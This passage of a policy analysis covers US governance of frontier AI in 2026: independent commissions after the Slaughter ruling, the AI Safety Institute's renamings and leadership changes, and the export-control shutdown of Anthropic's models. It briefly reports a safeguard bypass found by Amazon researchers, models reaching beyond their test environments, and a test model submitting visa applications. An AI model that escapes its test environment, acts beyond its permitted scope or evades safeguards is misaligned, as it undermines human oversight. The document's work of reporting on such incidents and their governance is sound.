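Congress might create a five-member commission that can reject a developer's safety protocol, block a release and fine a company that breaks its approved rules, and give the members for-cause protection. The commission would plainly meet the test in *Slaughter*, because it would apply a federal statute to private companies through binding decisions. Taking away its power to make rules or bring lawsuits probably wouldn't save that protection, since Roberts also counted binding in-house decisions as executive. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress likely can no longer protect members of commissions that wield executive power. Congress also couldn't reserve the power to dismiss members for itself, except by impeachment, under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986).

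Congress might try having an executive agency decide on each protocol and a specialist tribunal hear appeals, with the tribunal's members protected from removal by the president. Courts might uphold this protection, because Roberts expressly left open whether Congress can protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court, which sit outside the ordinary judiciary. But if only developers could appeal, the tribunal would do little about lenient approvals, because a developer wouldn't challenge a decision in its favor. The statute would have to let someone else appeal, such as a state attorney general or a public interest group.

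A panel that tests models and publishes its findings, but cannot block a release, has a much stronger legal case for independence. In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court repeated a 1976 distinction between the power to sue, which is executive, and investigative or informative work that helps Congress legislate. Roberts also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions. Every member of the majority except Thomas joined the passage on the 1976 distinction, and the three dissenters would allow far more than a panel of this kind.

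Even so, the boundary is uncertain. A testing panel needs access to unreleased models, and Roberts did not say whether forcing a company to hand one over would count as carrying out a mandate against that company. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies the ruling may affect. Congress could reduce the risk by letting another official demand access, but that official would answer to the president and could be slow to act.

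The panel's protection also depends on the legal effect of its findings. If a statute banned the release of any model that failed the panel's tests, the panel's decisions would in practice be binding, and its protection would be at risk in court. If the statute only required an agency head to publish reasons for overruling the panel, the protection would be much more likely to survive. The agency head could still approve a dangerous model on the president's orders, but would have to do so publicly, with the test results on the record.

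The third possibility is a body modeled on the Federal Reserve, with 14-year terms, its own income and privately owned regional testing laboratories. Its approvals would bind companies just as the commission's would, and it would have no founding-era precedent. Private banks own the regional Federal Reserve Banks, whose representatives help set monetary policy, so a close copy for AI would also give developers a vote on their own approvals.

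Congress could instead assign AI approvals to the Federal Reserve itself, but Roberts seems to have anticipated such a move. He wrote in a footnote to *Cook* that the ruling does not suggest Congress could give the bank extra regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

These limits apply only to the federal government, because *Slaughter* concerns the powers of the US president. A state's power to create an independent AI commission would depend on its own constitution. California, for example, could give its commissioners protection from removal that Congress can no longer give federal ones, if state law allowed it.

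### Officials below the top

The rulings leave more doubt about protection from dismissal for the subordinate officials who would do most of the work. An inferior officer exercises some government power under the supervision of somebody whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The head of model testing in a federal agency might be one. The Court held in 1886 that Congress can protect inferior officers whom a department head appoints, and *Morrison* upheld protection for another kind. *Slaughter* did not overrule either decision. But Roberts quoted James Madison on a "chain of dependence" that runs from the lowest officers up to the president, and Sotomayor saw little in Roberts's reasoning that would limit it to agency heads. The government's lawyer had accepted at the hearing that its argument extends to inferior officers.

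The law firm Jones Day says in *SCOTUS* (2026) that the decision makes it possible to argue that inferior officers and civil servants are also subject to the president's removal power. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and noted that it made no exception for civil service protections.

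For now, most career staff keep their legal protection against arbitrary dismissal, but it doesn't cover people in confidential or policy-making positions. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule had added tens of thousands of jobs to that category. The government might also classify an evaluator who reports on whether a model can help build a biological weapon as a policy-maker, and that could affect how candid the report is. Protecting such staff would make it easier for them to put an unwelcome result in writing, although a superior whom the president can dismiss could still overrule them.

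### Control without dismissal

Trump had extended his control over independent commissions well before the Court ruled, through Executive Order 14215, which he signed in February 2025. The order required many commissions to send significant draft rules for review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, before issuing them. Presidents had applied this review to executive agencies since 1981. The order also required officials throughout the executive branch, including commissioners, to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretation of the law.

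Under the order, White House review would mainly affect the general standard that an AI commission sets for every protocol, because the commission would issue that standard as a rule. A decision on one company's protocol isn't normally a rule and would probably avoid that review, but commissioners would still have to follow the attorney general's reading of the law. If the statute banned models that pose an "unreasonable" risk, and the attorney general advised that a 1% chance of catastrophe was reasonable, the order would require commissioners to accept that reading in every case. The more precisely Congress defined the acceptable risk, the less room the attorney general would have to interpret it.

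When Trump signed the order, a commissioner with for-cause protection could have defied it and forced him to argue that disobedience was neglect of duty. Since *Slaughter*, he can dismiss the commissioner without giving a reason. Congress can still slow a president down through measures such as quorum and supermajority rules, but it can't restore for-cause protection by ordinary legislation.

A later president could cancel the order and could also choose to leave commissioners alone. There is precedent for such restraint. The statute that created the Securities and Exchange Commission never gave its members for-cause protection, but Gorsuch noted that this had generally not prevented the agency from being independent in practice.

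## Case record: the US institute from 2023 to 2026

The US institute's independence has always depended on the government's own restraint. Congress did not create it by statute, its director has no fixed term, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has rewritten the institute's tasks, renamed it twice, removed a director after four days and told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tests.

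### An institute without a statute

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024, and its initial budget, set the next month, was $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

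The institute's early work followed Biden's priorities. In March 2024 Kelly described its purpose as reducing the risks of AI models, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. She also emphasized watermarking AI-generated content so that people can tell it from real material. According to NIST news items, the institute tested models jointly with its UK counterpart, drafted guidance to help developers assess and limit risks, and joined an international network of similar bodies. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to cooperate with its evaluations, but this was voluntary, so the institute could examine an unreleased model only if the developer let it.

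Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. This removed the presidential instruction behind the institute, but the Commerce Department kept the institute open. The institute's existence, the first channel of control, therefore depended on a decision by one department. For more than four months the institute had neither its founding order nor a new remit. It changed significantly in this period, and observers expected it to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

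A statute would have kept the institute's tasks in force until Congress changed them. MeriTalk reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making the institute a permanent unit of NIST.

### A new remit by press release

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security to justify "censorship and regulations", and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's guidance had been voluntary, so it had not legally limited anyone. Writing for Harvard's Kennedy School the next day, Paulo Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick also promised to keep AI systems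 secure to national security standards.

Lutnick's announcement gave the institute a list of tasks that differed from its earlier work in several ways.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce the risks of AI models | Evaluate and "enhance" American innovation while keeping systems secure |
| Risks | Risks from models in general, and fake content | "Demonstrable" national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
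| Industry | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary testing agreements, and a role as industry's main contact point in the government |
| Guidance | Drafts on assessing and limiting risks | Guidelines on security, and help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
| Rival countries' AI | Not a prominent part of its work | Compare it with American AI, track its adoption, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
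| Other governments | Joint tests and an international network | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and seek US dominance of international standards |

The new list of risks doesn't include a model escaping its developer's control, which California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The words "such as" would allow the institute to study this risk anyway. But the word "demonstrable" could be a problem for any body that reviews safety protocols, because protocols deal partly with abilities that a developer's models don't have yet.

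The unit's contact role and foreign role would also be hard to combine with approval. As the industry's contact point in government, it needs good relations with the companies whose products it tests. And if Congress made it an approver, it would apply rules to American developers while arguing against similar rules abroad.

Lutnick exerted control by changing the institute's remit. This was easy because the institute's tasks existed only as department policy, so he could replace them without a vote in Congress. The institute also had no superior in a secure position to defend it. A week later Craig Burkhardt (2025), in *NIST Announcements*, told an advisory committee about the change as NIST's acting director, and he also listed acting heads for NIST's finance and legal offices.

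Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). By July, Carvao saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

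Carson was largely right about the technical work. The institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. Two months later it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, on cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American ones. In early 2026 the institute asked for comments on draft advice about running automated tests of language models, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It evaluated another DeepSeek model that April.

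But these were evaluations of Chinese models, and a government that wanted to show American AI in the lead had no reason to suppress them. They are poor evidence of whether the institute could have published an unwelcome finding about an American company.

Carvao's view fits the institute's stated aims better. In March 2026 its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented slides listing five focus areas (NIST, 2026): spreading AI through the US economy, shaping international conditions in favor of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing for severe risks could come under secure deployment, but it wasn't a focus area of its own.

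### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the White House forced out the institute's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to a Washington Post report that Hansen summarizes, it did so after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. Burns had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. The company had told the Pentagon that it could not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

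A government could reasonably worry that a director who comes from one developer might favor it, and that other developers might not trust him with their unreleased models. But the usual remedy is to keep the director out of decisions about his former employer, and the timing suggests that the quarrel with Anthropic mattered more. The evidence for this motive comes mainly from one newspaper's account, which other outlets repeated.

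No law prevented the White House from removing an official who worked under both the director of NIST and the Commerce secretary, whatever the motive. The removal may also have made other candidates from frontier developers less willing to take the job, since any of those companies could fall out with a president.

At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the institute jointly: Michael Kratsios, who directs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official disclosed the invitation to The Information six months later, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

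Burns's successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. On 5 May the institute announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit new models for security testing before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. Later that month details of the three new agreements disappeared from its website, and the department gave no public explanation, according to Quartz. The agreements may well have survived, because in July Quartz still listed all five companies as working with the institute.

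Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking the job. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to a department official, everyone had understood from the outset that the post was interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had started three weeks earlier, became acting head and kept his NIST job.

The official account is plausible, because Raman had reportedly been assessing candidates for several weeks. But when Fall was appointed, the department told Hansen that Fall brought "the scientific leadership needed" for America to lead in evaluating models, which doesn't sound like a description of a caretaker. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, later cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall too. Nobody has given public evidence of this, however, and Khanna also described the departure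 as a resignation.

In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November. A long vacancy weakens a body even if nobody gives it an order. During this one, the person in charge also had to run all of NIST.

### The halt in publication

Administration officials, including Cairncross, had meanwhile told the institute to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented a new executive order. The institute would continue testing models internally. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes its account.

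Officials worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Trump's 2 June order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The institute's 2025 remit covered only unclassified evaluations, so the order gave other bodies a large part in work the institute had been doing.

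Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Because Budd belongs to the president's party, the issue is harder to dismiss as a partisan complaint.

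The halt wasn't complete. After the Journal's report, the institute published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. On 23 July it published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports tests it ran with the UK institute on another Moonshot model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks when the testers told it to.

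This report weakens the security explanation, because it disclosed how far the strongest American models could get, though without naming them. The UK institute's involvement may have made the report harder to hold back, or officials may have objected mainly to reports on individual American models.

Even the institute's evaluations of Chinese models may have become less complete. The government's AI Action Plan had told the institute to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party propaganda and to publish the results "as appropriate". In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026) cited a report that the latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda. He asked why Burns and Fall had left, why the agreements were missing and why publication had stopped, and requested an answer by 1 September. The department doesn't appear to have published one.

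The institute has continued to publish guidance. A recent draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers how to measure "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. Another document covers how to prepare for and respond to incidents while developers train and evaluate models. But in early December 2026, the newest model assessment on a NIST news list was still the July report on Kimi K3. The list is incomplete (it leaves out GLM-5.2), but it suggests model reports had become rare or had stopped.

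In this case, political influence came through instructions. Guidance for developers describes how to run a test, while a public report gives a particular model's results. If an approver could publish only guidance, outsiders could not check whether it had approved a model despite bad results.

### The White House reporting line

In autumn 2026 the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The 2025 renaming came with new tasks, but this one changed little except vocabulary. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the remit Lutnick announced in 2025 nearly word for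 word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The larger change was in who directed the staff. On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to the people deciding AI policy.

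In an Associated Press report of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former government officials said that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources and they differ on how formal the change was, but they agree on its direction. The institute was still formally part of NIST, so its official remit would not show the change.

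The Associated Press also reported that the institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. This is the same as its initial budget in 2024, without adjusting for inflation. Even without a cut, the flat budget limited how much of the work the institute could do as it took on more companies and more capable models.

### Politicization or ordinary accountability

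Some critics of the new reporting line fear that the White House will politicize the institute's work and have its findings changed or toned down to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that weakened agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI. Others think the institute could gain prominence, and perhaps money, by working more closely with the president's staff.

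There is a good case that much of this was normal democratic control. Lutnick had authority over the institute and chose to share that authority. Voters had elected a president who rejected Biden's approach to AI, and a unit that kept Biden's priorities would have ignored the election result. The institute also had little influence in its existing position. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the American system for vetting models hardly affects real outcomes, although it attributes this partly to the administration's sidelining of the institute.

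But the promised benefits had not arrived by November. About seven months after Lutnick's invitation, the institute still had its $10 million and no permanent director. It was also hard to tell who was accountable for the institute, although defenders of political control rely on voters knowing whom to blame. Budd addressed his complaint about publication to Kratsios and Cairncross, while Khanna sent his to Lutnick. An informal reporting line adds to the confusion, because Lutnick stays formally responsible for decisions that White House officials may be making.

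Burns's removal is the strongest evidence of politicization, if the reported motive is correct. But none of these reports describes anyone changing a test result. They show control over who led the institute and what it published, which is serious for a body whose main product is information. The claim that officials acted to please the industry has less support. OpenAI called for a stronger institute in early June, just before the halt became public, though a large developer may prefer a familiar federal tester to stricter rules.

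Rivalry inside the government could explain the halt just as well as either of these readings. The Journal called the June order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work the institute was already doing. Cairncross therefore helped to silence a unit whose work overlapped with a process he had backed, and he could have done so without wanting to help developers or punish Anthropic. An approver caught in a similar rivalry could be silenced even if the president had no view on the model it was reviewing.

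### Evidence from a body without protection

This history shows what one administration did to a testing body that had almost no legal protection. Most of the pressure came through appointments, remit and limits on publication, which is close to what Barkow expected. Even Burns was asked to resign, according to the Post. The institute never had for-cause protection, so its history cannot show whether that protection works. Testing Barkow's larger claim, that these channels matter for protected commissions too, requires a comparison with bodies that had protection.

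For-cause protection might have prevented Burns's removal, and Congress may still be able to give it to an official at his level after *Slaughter*. It wouldn't have stopped Lutnick from rewriting the remit or Cairncross from halting the reports. A statute that listed the institute's tasks and required it to publish its results would have made both actions much harder, since officials would have had to break the law or ask Congress to change it. *Slaughter* leaves Congress free to pass such a statute, but a president could still replace a director who insisted on following it.

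A body that approved safety protocols would probably face more pressure than the institute did, but it would also be harder to neglect. The institute could go for months without a permanent director because no company needed its approval to release a model. If developers did need that approval, they would have strong reason both to complain about a vacancy and to care who filled it.

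## Case record: US release decisions under direct executive control in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models worldwide for 18 days. Congress had passed no AI law that gave anyone this power. Cabinet members and White House staff made the decision in about a day, after the head of another technology company spoke to the Treasury Secretary. This is the closest real-world test so far of a president's own officials controlling the release of frontier models. It is weaker evidence about the approval of safety protocols, because the officials judged the models rather than the documents behind them.

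### The order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organizations so they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. The White House then drafted an executive order on testing such models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lobbied Trump not to sign it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Trump postponed signing it. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while technology companies wanted 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June set the period at 30 days (Aletihad, 2026).

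Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the central decision is which models count as "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon, makes that decision after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. The threshold depends only on a model's cyber abilities, and the tests behind it are classified. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

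The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The order specifies no response to poor test results. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

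That promise limits only section 3, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Those included the Commerce Department's power over exports, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used ten days later. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

The order didn't mention the US institute, but it required the agencies to consult the director of NIST, the institute's parent body. According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said the institute was told to take down its announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked on the order. That would explain why the details disappeared from its website in May.

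### Four days in June

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the launch date several times and the government had not objected.

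Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about another matter. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he mentioned the finding and that they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

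Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said a call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Lutnick's letter, which arrived soon after 5 p.m., required Anthropic to get a license before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and warned of civil and criminal penalties.

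The government treats giving a foreigner access to a controlled model as an export, even inside the United States, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking him to explain the restrictions, according to Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. On 26 June the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

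In between, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new filter. By the company's figures, the filter blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but it also refuses harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government wider access to future models before release, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests and research. No law required any of this. Some of it continued earlier cooperation, but a company whose main products are offline is in a poor position to refuse such requests.

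### Who decided, and on what evidence

Lutnick signed the letter, but several officials seem to have shared the decision. On one call, Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Politico. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* reports that Amodei's arguments did not persuade Bessent or Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In the same account, a White House official said they had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof".

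Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the fullest official explanation in July. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks itself, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, but Commerce doesn't need their formal agreement to send a letter telling a single company that it needs a license.

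A member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, and he replied that assessment was the US institute's job. Yet Anthropic says the institute's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's specialist testers thought better of the safeguards than the officials who acted, though they may have reached that view only after the shutdown. Outsiders can't easily check this, because officials had told the institute to stop publishing its reports on models.

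Other evidence also favored Anthropic, although much of it came from the company. Anthropic found in its own tests that less capable models, including some from competitors, could produce the results in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. An administration official answered that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. That is a reason to investigate further, since a gap in a stronger model's safeguards could expose more, but the government hasn't published evidence that Amazon's technique exposed anything beyond what weaker models could do.

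Lutnick's letter did not give specific details of the security concern, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Anthropic could apply for a license, but only to the department that had imposed the requirement, and in practice it negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, filed the first lawsuit on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left a court with little reason to rule.

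The legal question therefore remains open. Rasser points out that when a foreigner uses a model running on American servers, the software never leaves the country, so export law may not apply. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A future administration could send a similar letter without knowing whether it was lawful, and the company would lose its customers while the question was unresolved.

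### The Pentagon dispute and the suspicion of retaliation

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", without the exceptions for surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic insisted on. When the two sides failed to agree, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American business. The label bars defense contractors from using the models in their work for the Pentagon. Rasser recounts that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that eight other companies, including OpenAI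 and Google, signed deals with the Pentagon that allow "lawful operational use".

Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the administration as still fighting for the designation in federal courts.

Fortune reports that Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the export controls. He said Amodei had refused to act and the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly. White House officials called them a last resort. Sacks is not neutral, since in the previous October he had accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it.

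Events in the weeks before the launch are better evidence of a security motive. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm's access when the government asked. But the episode had damaged trust, and the Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. If that report is right, Jassy's call may have given officials an occasion to take a step they were already considering.

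The administration also restrained a company with which it was on good terms. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the government cleared a wider launch about twelve days later. Nine days before the limited release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at a summit of world leaders. But the government made its request before OpenAI's launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an ultimatum three days after Anthropic's. The difference might reflect favoritism, or everyone might have learned from the fight over Fable 5 to talk earlier.

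Retaliation remains unproven. The security concern is enough to explain why officials acted, but it is a less convincing reason for the 90-minute deadline. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Amazon's motives are also unclear. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose if the company was seriously damaged, and Jassy may not have expected his comments to lead to export controls. Rasser argues that letting private, unvalidated corporate claims determine public outcomes is "the very definition of capture", but this overstates the case, because capture is a lasting tendency and the NSA reportedly looked at the findings before the government acted. Still, a chief executive raised a concern about another company's product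 directly with a cabinet member, and the product was withdrawn the next day. A smaller company with an equally good report might have struggled to get anyone's attention.

### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Officials finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and invited companies to a briefing a few days later. The order had called for the agencies to design the framework with developers, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before that briefing, according to Semafor. The White House did not publish the framework. In a letter dated 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies urged Trump to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

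Critics call the result de facto licensing. In June, an administration official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. A person familiar with the events told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House". In July, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the voluntary route. Section 3(c) still accurately described the order, but a company deciding whether to cooperate also had to consider that Lutnick might send another letter.

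No statute makes it an offense to release a frontier model without permission, though the MONITOR Act's licensing plan would. A developer could therefore refuse to take part and hope to avoid consequences. The 2026 arrangement still has much of a license's force, but it lacks the protections a licensing law would normally give developers: a standard to meet, a time limit for the decision and a route of appeal.

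The secrecy could also hide favoritism. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a White House that secretly approves early access to a powerful new model for the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported such a case, but the example shows that control over who gets a model early is valuable even if every model eventually reaches the public.

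### The September accord and the SI Force

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models had reached beyond their test environments. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six companies signed an accord in response to growing concern about such models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI; Amazon did not sign.

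The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses it from outside, and a committee of independent board members oversees them all. This resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but the accord lacks the regulator's approval and the punishment for breaches. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

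A few days later Trump named the leaders of a White House task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, is one of its vice chairs. Under *Slaughter*, Trump could remove Ferguson from the commission for disagreeing with him about an AI company.

According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, another vice chair, is responsible for building the system through which developers report hacks, breaches and other incidents. Anthropic will therefore send its most damaging information to an official who has publicly called its chief executive a liar. A developer in that position has a reason to report as little as it can, which would make the system less useful for safety.

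*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned all developers that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate correction. On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

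On 3 December the administration announced dates for the accord's commitments. By 31 December each of the six companies is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Because each company hires its own auditor, the auditor has the same incentive to be lenient as an IVO that a developer chooses and pays.

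### Faults of procedure and faults of control

A law could have required the same officials, answering to the same president, to make a written finding, get a test from the US institute and choose the mildest restriction that would deal with the risk. Under such a law, they might have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique, or told it to suspend only Fable 5 while it trained a new filter. Something close to this eventually happened, but only after a worldwide shutdown. The short deadline, missing reasons and excessive remedy are therefore mostly faults of procedure. Rasser makes a similar argument and proposes a statutory agency with emergency powers and safeguards against capture.

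Timing accounts for some of this. The dispute broke out ten days after Trump signed the June order, which gave officials until 1 August to design a process. But once they had produced a framework, they chose to keep it secret. Direct control made that easy, because the people who wrote the framework also decided whether anyone else could read it.

A better procedure would not have removed the conflict of interest. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court over another matter while deciding whether the company could sell its main products. It could also use military contracts, export controls and access to officials as leverage in that dispute. Even a careful written finding would have come from people the president could dismiss, and Anthropic's supporters would have had reason to doubt it.

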